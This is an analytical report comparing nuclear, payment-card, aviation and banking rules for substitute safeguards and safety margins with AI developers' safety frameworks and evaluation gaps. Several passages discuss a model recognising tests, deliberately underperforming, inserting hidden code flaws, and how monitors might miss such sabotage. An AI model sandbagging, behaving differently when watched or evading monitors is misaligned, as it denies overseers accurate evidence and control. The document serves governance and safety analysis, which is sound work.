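An hourly watch does very little about this. If a fire starts at a random moment and the rounds are short, the chance that someone comes by within *t* minutes is about *t*/60, or 8% for five minutes and 13% for eight. That person would then have to put the fire out almost at once, and not every fire watch is trained to try. The plant has lost time, but the patrol mostly provides information, and the detectors would already have reported the fire.

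The NRC suggests wrapping the damaged section in a blanket of non-combustible material such as ceramic fibre, after calculating whether the cables might overheat inside it and whether the supports could bear the weight in an earthquake. Alternatively, the plant could install a more sensitive system that detects a fire in its earliest stages. In either case, the plant should tell the operators exactly what to do to save the pump.

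The blanket replaces some of the time that the barrier used to provide. The early detection system also gains time by letting the brigade set off sooner. If neither works, the instructions help operators deal with the consequence of the damaged cable. The NRC gives no figure for how long the blanket would last, so a real plant would still have to show that the blanket adds more than the few minutes the brigade needs.

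### Two watches that were not enough

In 1996 the NRC found a similar problem at a real plant, Palisades in Michigan, which had several design faults that could have made it hard to shut the reactor down safely after a fire. The plant relied entirely on hourly patrols while it worked out how to correct the faults. It had not told the operators about them or given them a temporary plan for shutting down. After a fire in one of the affected areas, the operators would have had to work out what had gone wrong and make many repairs before the plant was safe.

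The patrols had some value because they might have caught a fire early. But the faults were in the third layer, where the plant had done nothing, even though briefing the operators would have been cheap and quick. The NRC proposed a fine of $50,000.

The Waterford plant in Louisiana had the right measure but weakened it by redefining it. Its earlier procedure limited each continuous fire watch to a single fire area. The plant rewrote the procedure so that one person could patrol several areas, returning to each about every 15 minutes, and still called this a continuous watch. Inspectors questioned the change in 1995. The plant replied that it had followed a letter from the NRC to another plant, and that its fire protection was no less effective.

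In August 1998, the NRC staff rejected both arguments. The letter had allowed one person to cover several zones inside one fire area, where somebody would always be present. Waterford had not shown that its new watch was equivalent to the old one.

Like Waterford's, the approved arrangement lets a room go unseen for about 15 minutes. The difference is presumably that someone elsewhere in the same fire area has a reasonable chance of smelling smoke, while someone on the far side of a fire wall does not. But continuous watches are mainly for places without detectors, and in a fire like the one under the cracked barrier, the cable would last roughly half that time.

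The NRC says most of its reviews found the plants' measures appropriate, though it gives no count. Some measures stayed in place for years, which is a separate problem from choosing the wrong measure.

### Payment cards and aircraft

Companies that handle card payments have a more general test, which does not depend on knowing the layout of a room. They have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A company that cannot meet one of its requirements as written, because of a documented technical or business constraint, may use a "compensating control" instead. The standard's Appendix B sets the conditions. The control must:

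- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
- provide a similar level of defence against the same risk
- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements
- address the additional risk that comes from not meeting the original requirement
- work now and in the future, since it cannot make up for a task the company failed to do in the past.

The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose a company has to encrypt administrators' passwords when it sends them across a network, but an old system cannot do it. The company might point out that its passwords are long and that it locks an account after several wrong guesses. These measures are not an adequate substitute, because a long password is no safer than a short one if an intruder can read it in transit, and because the standard already requires strong passwords and lockouts. A control that the standard requires only elsewhere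 may count, and so may an existing control combined with a new one.

The company has to record the constraint, the purpose of the original requirement, the risk, how it tested the control, and how it will maintain it. An assessor reviews this at least once a year.

A 2010 disagreement in the nuclear industry illustrates the "above and beyond" condition. Plants had found that a fire could damage several circuits at once and trigger equipment that should not have operated. Industry representatives proposed to compensate with the rounds that operators already made once per 8- or 12-hour shift. These rounds alone added nothing new, and the NRC said that they were not enough by themselves. It did accept them at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, in combination with extra monitoring of the fire detection system.

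American aviation law has a shorter test. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design, it must find that the design meets the safety rules, or that any rules it does not meet are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer proposes the compensating factors and argues that they are adequate, but the FAA decides whether they are. It records in a memorandum which rule the design does not literally meet, what compensates for this, and why the result is as safe.

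An FAA finding of equivalent safety normally lasts as long as the design approval, so it is not a temporary measure. Slightly worse protection adds far less risk over six weeks than over decades, which probably explains why the FAA requires full equivalence while the NRC will accept a fire watch that is less safe than a working gas system.

### The interim measures in Anthropic's policy

Among AI developers' policies, earlier versions of Anthropic's contained the clause closest to these tests. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models that reached certain capability thresholds needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and against model theft by most attackers short of a state that specifically targets the company.

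If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give "the same level of assurance" as the full standard but be faster or simpler to implement. Anthropic said it might, for example, block the model's responses, switch to a less capable model in a particular domain, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in an isolated network used for nothing else.

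Some of these measures meet the payment-card conditions better than others. If Anthropic refused all requests about dangerous biology, it would protect against misuse at least as well as a good filter would, but it would also refuse legitimate researchers. An isolated network addresses the same risk as the normal security measures in a different way. But ASL-3 already required monitoring, so making the monitor more sensitive would be an improvement only if it could recognise the attacks, and a monitor that has never learned to detect a certain trick may miss it at any setting.

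In principle, the clause was stricter than the NRC's approach, because Anthropic required temporary measures to give the same assurance as permanent ones. Under the clause, if no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security, though it expected this would rarely be necessary.

The weakness was that nobody outside Anthropic had to agree that the plan gave the same assurance, though executives would share it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Waterford plant had also concluded that its new fire watch was just as effective, and it took an outside inspector to question that conclusion.

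Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raised another objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and scored 12 frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On the criterion covering the interim measures, they gave Anthropic 50% and objected that the measures "are not pre-defined". More generally, they found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, which leaves outsiders little to assess until the risk has arrived.

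These scores rate only what the documents promise, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that actual practice may differ. Anthropic could also reply that it cannot specify substitutes for safeguards on models that do not exist yet, which is partly true. But the nuclear industry had the same difficulty, and it fixed measures in advance for common faults and evaluated unusual ones case by case. A failed filter is a common fault, so Anthropic could have written down what it would block, and how quickly, if one of its filters stopped working.

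Anthropic has since dropped the clause, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains no provision for interim measures. Such a provision would also have less use now, because Anthropic no longer defines future safeguards through fixed lists of controls, which it came to consider "overly rigid". Instead, it asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting all of them alone. It publishes its own goals in a roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments".

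Two kinds of commitment remain. Anthropic says it will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones. It also has some commitments that depend on its competitors. For example, if it had or was about to have a model that could automate AI research, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained. This commitment would lapse if Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

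Anthropic's policy is much less clear about what happens if a safeguard fails for a few weeks. Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy deviations from the practices it has described, including temporary ones, generally in its next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that changes do not significantly increase the risk, but only for ongoing changes "as opposed to temporary" ones. Anthropic may well put a good substitute in place anyway, but the policy would let it leave a safeguard off for a month without one, as long as it reported this afterwards.

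Opinions of the rewrite differ. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. Whether the change does any good overall will depend on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin is more critical. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of his complaints is that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about the risk.

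GovAI's point about commitments that a company would break is reasonable, but it applies less to the interim-measures clause, which was one of the easier commitments to keep because Anthropic could choose the measure itself. Without that clause, the policy has no standard for judging whether a temporary substitute is adequate.

Anthropic has shown how a developer could test whether one method is as good as another. In February, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months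 early.

Anthropic also assessed its own work here, and the system was an addition to its defences, not a stopgap. Still, a comparison with the old method on the same filters is much better evidence of equivalence than an executive's opinion, and Waterford offered nothing similar.

### A hypothetical gap in AI testing

The same reasoning applies to an evaluation gap. Suppose a developer wants a new model to write code for its internal systems, and the developer's policy requires evidence that the model will not sabotage them. The developer runs 500 simulated tasks in which the model could insert a hidden flaw, and it never does. But in nearly all of the tasks, the model shows signs of suspecting a test, as Mythos 5.2 did when the UK AI Security Institute tested it.

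The developer has lost its evidence about what the model does when it thinks the work is real, though the tests still show that the model behaves well when it thinks it is being watched. Any substitute that uses the same 500 tasks, or similar ones, has the same problem.

| Proposed substitute | Does it rest on the same faulty test? | Does it add to what the developer already does? | Adequate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
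| Run 1,000 more tasks of the same kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have an outside evaluator repeat the tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have another model read the transcripts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Point to existing code review | No | No | No |
| Add a monitor that raised no alarms in the 500 tasks | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Add a monitor that catches flaws planted on purpose | Mostly not | Yes | In part |
| Let the model change code only after two engineers approve | No | Yes | Yes, if the engineers can keep up |

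Using an outside evaluator does not stop the model from recognising a test. Of the inadequate substitutes, this is the most tempting because independence is usually a good thing. It would help if the worry were that the developer had run the tests carelessly or misreported them. The extra 1,000 tasks make the result more precise but no more relevant.

The monitor is harder to judge. It is separate software that looks for suspicious code, so it seems to belong to a different layer. But if the developer's only evidence that the monitor works is that it raised no alerts in the 500 tasks, that evidence comes from the faulty test. The model did nothing wrong in those tasks, so the monitor may have raised no alerts because it works and there was nothing to find, or because it would have missed a flaw if there had been one.

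To test the monitor, the developer could have engineers hide flaws in ordinary-looking code, instruct models to do the same, and count how many flaws the monitor catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, the developer has evidence about the monitor that does not depend on the model's good behaviour. Evaluation awareness matters less here because the model has been told to attack. The model could still hold back, which is a good reason to include flaws written by people.

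Approval by two engineers is the nearest equivalent to the ceramic blanket, because it works whatever the model believes about its situation. It also creates a new risk that tired reviewers will approve changes without checking them carefully, since a model can write far more code than two people can read. The developer would have to limit how much code the model submits, and could plant some flaws in the queue to see whether the engineers catch them.

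The developer must also not count the same protection twice. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the company already uses monitoring, code review and sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment. Such a company could not offer its ordinary code review to compensate for a failed test, just as the nuclear plants could not offer rounds their operators were already making. It would need to add something, such as a second reviewer or a check on every change instead of a sample.

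A staff survey like the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6 can be partly independent of benchmark results. Employees who have worked with a model for weeks know things that a benchmark does not measure, so their answers need not share its faults. But if they mainly know the model through its test results, the survey adds little to those results. The developer would have to ask employees what they base their opinions on.

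It should be easier for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant to have a substitute measure in place on time. A plant gets an hour because the reactor is already running when someone finds the fault. A developer that discovers a gap before it starts using a model can set up the monitor and the approvals first, so it needs no period without protection.

Even if both measures work, they only limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do. The developer still does not know whether the model is trustworthy, so it should record the original requirement as unmet. The measures also cover only this one use. If the developer later sells the model to the public, customers will decide what the model may change and who checks its work, and many will not ask two engineers to approve every line. The developer would need a different substitute for the decision to sell, and it might not find one.

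## Adding a safety margin to a weak measurement

If an organisation knows roughly how far wrong a flawed test could be, it can keep using the test and add a safety margin to the measured risk or subtract one from the threshold. European banks have detailed rules for calculating this margin. AI developers have tried several looser versions and dropped some of them.

### The margin of conservatism in banking

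Banks must hold capital to absorb losses when borrowers do not repay. Since 2004, international rules have allowed some banks to calculate part of this capital with their own statistical models. Two of the main estimates are the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and the loss given default (LGD), the share of the amount owed that the bank then loses. A bank that underestimates either holds too little capital. Holding less capital is also cheaper, so supervisors have good reason to watch for optimistic errors.

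EU law therefore requires banks to add a "margin of conservatism" that reflects the likely size of their estimation errors. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that issues guidance to banks and their supervisors, explained how in the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), which have applied since January 2021. A bank first lists everything that could make its estimate wrong and sorts the list into categories:

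- **Category A** covers faults in the data or the method, such as missing default dates, outdated ratings, or data from outside the bank that may not represent its own customers.
- **Category B** covers changes that make the past a worse guide to the future, such as looser lending standards or a new insolvency law.
- **Category C** is the general estimation error, the statistical uncertainty that remains even when the data are clean and nothing has changed.

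The bank then corrects whatever it can. A correction may move the figure up or down, and the bank has to show that the result really is its best estimate. Only then does it add the margins, which cover the faults it could not correct and any uncertainty that the corrections introduced:

final estimate = best estimate + margin A + margin B + margin C

Margins A and B can be zero but not negative, and margin C must be above zero. A bank therefore can't use a favorable finding in one category to offset an unfavorable one in another.

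The correction comes before the margin. If a bank knows that its figures are about 10% too low and adds a 10% margin without first correcting them, the whole margin offsets the known error and none is left for errors it doesn't know about.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank has 10,000 yearly records of small-business loans, and 200 of them show a default, for an observed default rate of 2%. The bank then discovers that an old computer system recorded some defaults as normal repayments. It checks a sample of the paper files and concludes that the system probably missed 20 defaults, but could have missed 35.

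The best estimate is now 220 out of 10,000, or 2.2%. Margin A is 0.15 percentage points, which covers the other 15 defaults the system may have missed.

The bank also relaxed its lending standards last year. The new loans make up a fifth of its lending, and the bank thinks their default rate could be one percentage point higher, so margin B is 0.2 percentage points.

For margin C, the bank can use the standard error of the default rate, √(0.022 × 0.978 / 10,000), which is about 0.15 percentage points. To be 90% confident that the true rate is not above its figure, it multiplies this by 1.28 and gets 0.19 points. This assumes that defaults are independent, which they are not in a recession, so a real bank would probably need a larger margin.

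| Step | Default rate |
| --- | --- |
| Observed rate | 2.00% |
| Best estimate, after correcting for missed defaults | 2.20% |
| Margin A, for the uncertainty in that correction | + 0.15 |
| Margin B, for looser lending standards | + 0.20 |
| Margin C, for general estimation error | + 0.19 |
| Final estimate | 2.74% |

On €100 million of loans, if the bank loses 40% of the money whenever a borrower defaults, its expected yearly loss rises from €0.88 million at the best estimate to about €1.1 million. (The 40% would need a margin of its own.)

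Under the EBA's guidelines, a bank that adds a margin must still deal with the cause of the error. It has to plan a repair within a reasonable time, depending on how much the error matters. Once it has repaired a fault everywhere the fault had an effect, it can remove the margin. Suppose the bank goes through all the old files and finds 27 missed defaults. The best estimate rises to 2.27%, but margin A disappears, so the final estimate falls to 2.66%. The bank has a reason to do the work, because its final estimate fell even though it found more defaults than it expected.

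The bank also has to report the margins internally by category and consider whether they have become so large that they distort the estimate. If they have, improving the model matters more than increasing the margin.

### Problems with the banking method

In a discussion paper, the EBA (2026) acknowledged that calculating margins A and B sometimes takes more effort than the risk justifies, and suggested an optional simpler method. It also found that banks calculate margin C in very different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. The consultation closed on 10 May, and the EBA left any changes to future policy work.

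*Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment of the credit risk*, one of the replies, suggested that a bank should need no margin when a data fault affects only a very small share of its sample, for example less than 1%. But because defaults are rare, even a small share of faulty records can matter. In the example above, 1% of the sample is 100 records, and if all of them turned out to be hidden defaults, the observed rate would be 3% instead of 2%. The exemption would be safe only if the faulty records were much like the others.

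Margin C can also give strange results when a bank has seen few defaults. Suppose the bank lends to 50 large utilities and none defaults in a year. At the same 90% confidence, the true default rate could be as high as 4.5%, more than the final estimate for the small businesses. Nobody believes the utilities are riskier, but the bank has too little data to show that they aren't, so almost the whole estimate is margin.

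Banks have to estimate how much of an unused credit line a customer in trouble will draw before defaulting. Under a July 2025 EBA draft, a bank that cannot reasonably estimate this for some of its lending could use a fixed figure of at least 100%, in effect assuming that the customer draws everything. The bank would then have to check that figure against what happened.

### Alert thresholds and re-test intervals

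An AI developer can build a margin into its frontier safety framework by setting the alarm below the level it considers dangerous. In outline:

alert threshold = dangerous level − growth expected before the next test − possible error in the test

If a score of 60% would be dangerous, the alarm should be set 9 points lower, at 51%, when models gain about 5 points between tests and the test may read 4 points too low.

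Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses such a margin. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds meant to warn the company if a model might reach one of these levels before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between an alert threshold and a critical level a "safety buffer". If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

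Google DeepMind may also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it. The company first assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it judges that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, its response may include updating the threshold. There is a fair argument for this, since an alert that every new model triggers soon stops being informative. But a bank may remove a margin for a fault only after repairing the fault. Google DeepMind can shrink its buffer because it judges that the model is not dangerous, even though the buffer was meant to protect against errors in that judgement.

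The alert has also become less mechanical. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind tied a specific alert threshold to a set of evaluations. In version 3.1, the threshold may also depend on expert assessments and other information. This helps when a test is saturated, but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a model has triggered the alert.

The size of the buffer also depends on how often the developer tests, because a model can improve between tests. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 2023, Anthropic re-tested its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts better algorithms, and every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, according to *Anthropic rewrote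 its RSP*, a post critical of the changes. The post also objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, when it could have committed to one at least every six months.

The time interval was the cruder of the two triggers. Anthropic used it because it had no way to measure how much elicitation had improved. This trigger was also becoming more important, since Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. The interval Anthropic doubled was therefore the one that covered this growing source of progress.

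The version of the same policy that applied from May 2025 had two other margins. The first allowed for the possibility that someone would steal a model, or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, and make it more dangerous in the months after testing. Anthropic admitted that estimating this was "very difficult given the state of research today", and used informal forecasts. The second was a checkpoint below its two thresholds for automated AI research. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out.

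A checkpoint like that saves a lot of testing until a model passes it. The developer then needs a test of the real threshold, and by the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic did not have one that worked.

Anthropic's current policy no longer contains the section that set these rules. Its regular Risk Reports are the nearest replacement, but they do not necessarily include new measurements. Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It suggests that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. These would again act as alert thresholds.

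One way for a model to meet Anthropic's current threshold is to double the rate of AI progress. METR's central estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic was just short of double, but its upper estimate was well above it, so using the upper estimate as a safety margin would change the result. The comparison is rough, partly because the threshold refers to overall progress, which does not double just because researchers become twice as productive.

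### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The one general requirement for a margin is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that signs it sets measurable tiers for each systemic risk, defined at least partly by what a model can do. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to take account of three things:

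- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as too little elicitation, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments
- the chance that safeguards fail, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off.

This partly resembles the banking categories, because weak elicitation is a fault in the method, as in category A, and later improvements are a change in circumstances, as in category B. The mention of past accuracy is especially useful. Banks compare their predicted default rates with the actual ones, and a developer could similarly compare its conclusions about a model at release with what people later got the model to do.

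The Code does not give a formula or a minimum size for a safety margin. Before putting a model on the market, a developer has to send the Commission's AI Office a report describing its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would stop holding. An official can therefore ask why a margin is 5 points and not 15, but has no number to compare it with.

The Code also keeps a flexible version of the re-test interval. Developers run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, but must justify. They must also try to reduce the margin they need. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation that matches what potential misusers could manage, for example by adapting the model's tools, its fine-tuning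 or the computing power it can use during the test.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | In force, in the version of April 2026 |
| Safety margin in the EU Code | In force for signatories, which choose the size |
| Trigger points in the EU Code | In force for signatories, which choose the points |
| Anthropic's re-test every three months | Lengthened to six months in October 2024 |
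| Anthropic's re-test at four times the effective compute or after six months | No longer in its policy |
| Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint | No longer in its policy |

A margin also needs a measurable threshold, and many developers do not have one. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But all 12 developers they reviewed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

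### A hypothetical test score

Suppose a developer has a test of 200 hacking tasks and has decided that a score of 65% would be dangerous. Its new model scores 40%. The developer knows that outsiders usually get more out of its models than its own testers do, so it checks how four older models scored when it re-tested them with the best methods available six months after release.

| Model | Score at release | Score six months later | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the first score |
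| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12% | 18% | 6 | 50% |
| Second | 19% | 26% | 7 | 37% |
| Third | 25% | 34% | 9 | 36% |
| Fourth | 30% | 42% | 12 | 40% |

The average gain was 8.5 points, so the best estimate of the new model's score in six months is 48.5%. The largest gain was 12 points, so the developer adds the 3.5-point difference as margin A. The developer also plans to give customers a search tool that was not part of the test. A trial with an older model suggested that the tool could add up to 4 points, so margin B is 4 points. The statistical error on 200 tasks, calculated as for the bank, gives a margin C of 4.4 points.

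48.5 + 3.5 + 4 + 4.4 = 60.4

The result is under 65%, so the developer could conclude the model is safe to release, as far as hacking is concerned. But the gains in the table grow with the score. If better methods raise scores proportionally, the largest past gain, 50%, would take the new model from 40% to 60%. With the same margins B and C, the total is 68.4%, and the developer can no longer rule out the danger.

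Four past models are not enough to show which calculation is right. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve margin C, but the second total would still be about 66%. The developer would do better to put more effort into elicitation before release, so that the answer depends less on an allowance.

Public evidence about the size of real elicitation gains is thin, and some of it is worrying. The experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on one test. The same effect here would take the model from 40% to over 80%, which is more than any allowance based on the four older models would have covered. But that was a single test, and the scaffold may not double results on other tasks.

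In an earlier case, the margin seems to have been wide enough. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This is a good argument when the distance is large, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the testing is just as good.

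### When a margin does not work

A safety margin suits a measurement error with a known direction and a limited size. Weak elicitation fits this description fairly well, because it makes a model look less capable than it is, and past re-tests give some idea of how much. A margin is less useful for a saturated test, because once a model scores above the danger line, adding a margin only confirms that the developer can't rule the danger out. A margin can't be used at all if no test exists, because there is no score to add it to.

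Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case. A model that could solve 80% of the hacking tasks might solve only 40% because it recognises the test and has some reason to look harmless. The developer knows the direction of this error but not its size. The developer's past re-tests do not help much, because they measured the gain from better methods in models that were presumably trying. A model that held back in the first test could also hold back in the re-test, and the small gain would make the allowance look generous.

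Statistics can make this problem harder to see. The model never inserted a hidden flaw in the 500 simulated tasks, so we can say with 90% confidence that its true rate of sabotage in such tasks is below about 0.5%. That margin accounts for random variation among tasks of this kind, but not for the chance that the model behaves differently in real work.

A crude margin is arguably still better than none. A developer that adds nothing for weak elicitation has in effect chosen a margin of zero, which is almost certainly too low. Banks cannot leave out a margin just because it is hard to calculate, and the EBA's 100% figure for credit lines is itself very crude.

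That figure works because the bank knows roughly what the worst case is: the customer draws the whole line.

If a model may be failing a test on purpose, the equivalent worst case is that it can do everything the test covers. A developer that added a margin of 10 points would have no evidence that 10 was closer to the truth than 50. It might also treat the matter as settled and put off building a better test, which is why banks have to plan a repair even after they add a margin. A developer that assumes the worst case has to choose safeguards as though the model had the dangerous ability, whatever its score, so the test no longer affects the decision.

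## Applying stronger safeguards when a test cannot rule out danger

In 2025, three leading AI developers each applied stronger safeguards as a precaution for the first time, because they could no longer confidently rule out that a model could help someone make biological or similar weapons. Precautionary safeguards have since become the industry's main way to compensate for a gap in evaluation.

### Who has to prove what

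The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, releasing it without stronger safeguards is unacceptably risky.
2. A developer may therefore leave the safeguards out only if it can show that the model lacks the ability.
3. The available tests cannot show this.
4. So the developer must apply the safeguards, or hold the model back if it has none that work.

The second premise is the controversial one because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Someone who thinks safeguards require a positive finding of danger could accept every test score, agree that the tests are inconclusive, and still release the model without safeguards.

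Where the burden belongs depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. A developer that only compared costs would apply the safeguards whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above a break-even point:

break-even probability = cost of the safeguards / (harm without them × share of the harm they prevent)

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability would cause $1 billion of damage without safeguards, and filters that cost $20 million would prevent 80% of it. The filters break even if the probability that the model has the ability is 20 / (1,000 × 0.8), or 2.5%. The developer could therefore reasonably leave them out only if it were more than 97.5% sure that the model lacks the ability.

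If the only option is to hold the model back, which prevents all the damage but costs $500 million in lost sales, the break-even probability rises to 50%. If the filters are cheap but prevent only 5% of the damage because they address the wrong danger, the break-even probability is 40%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. But they suggest why developers have been quick to add filters on weak evidence and much slower to withhold models.

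### Biological weapons, 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which no earlier model had needed. It did so because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had crossed it.

Anthropic (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, because a person needs more than correct answers to make a weapon. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

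The safeguards followed a plan that Anthropic outlined in October 2024. It had four layers of protection against misuse: access rules for different kinds of customers, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks. Separate security measures would make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic says it did this alone and at reasonable cost.

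In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, a "High" rating for biology. At that level, the company's frontier safety framework calls for stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the level.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends extra time reasoning, reached one of the company's alert thresholds for help with such weapons. This gave the company a reason to act before any test showed the danger itself.

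The evidence in biology can be mixed, as OpenAI's later results show. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares several models with human experts at working out why a laboratory experiment failed. Every model beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on 350 unpublished virology questions, but every model fell below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about published laboratory procedures.

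OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in biology. It also counts a refusal as a correct answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer.

The rating has become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card, from November 2025, covers it in a sentence beginning "Like other recent models", and the GPT-5.3-Codex card, published three months later, uses the same words.

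### GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model could do this.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that every one required finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It has a test for each of these three skills. A model that can do what the threshold describes should pass all three tests, so OpenAI can rule out the ability if a model fails one. A model that passes all three may still lack the ability, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For instance, the simulated networks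 have no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder.

OpenAI also had an outside security company, Irregular, test the model.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Same score | Same score |
| CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, on attacks in a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
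| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

In a separate test by Irregular of attacks with several stages, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. A developer that required positive proof of danger could have cited this result and released the model without stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied them because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's own tests, which was the right decision if the burden of proof is on the developer.

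OpenAI had ruled out High for the earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it was not consistent enough, but the evidence for that may be weak. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, and the two models' scores on it differ by three points. OpenAI ran only 34 of the challenges, so the sampling error on either score could be about five points. If CVE-Bench decided the matter, OpenAI ruled out the danger for one model based on a difference that could be due to chance. The gap on the Cyber Range is much larger, so CVE-Bench may not have been the deciding test. A precautionary rule also needs a safety margin, or it will take effect only once a model has clearly passed the threshold.

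As safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of an attack, kept a running record of each account's suspicious behaviour, and asked people who often did risky security work to verify their identity. All four mainly address what customers might do with the model.

### The dispute over long-range autonomy

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out another set of safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to protect against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The accusation had legal weight because a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. A violation could cost a company millions of dollars.

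Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported both sides of the dispute. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber ability. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later cited the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating.

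OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intention in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

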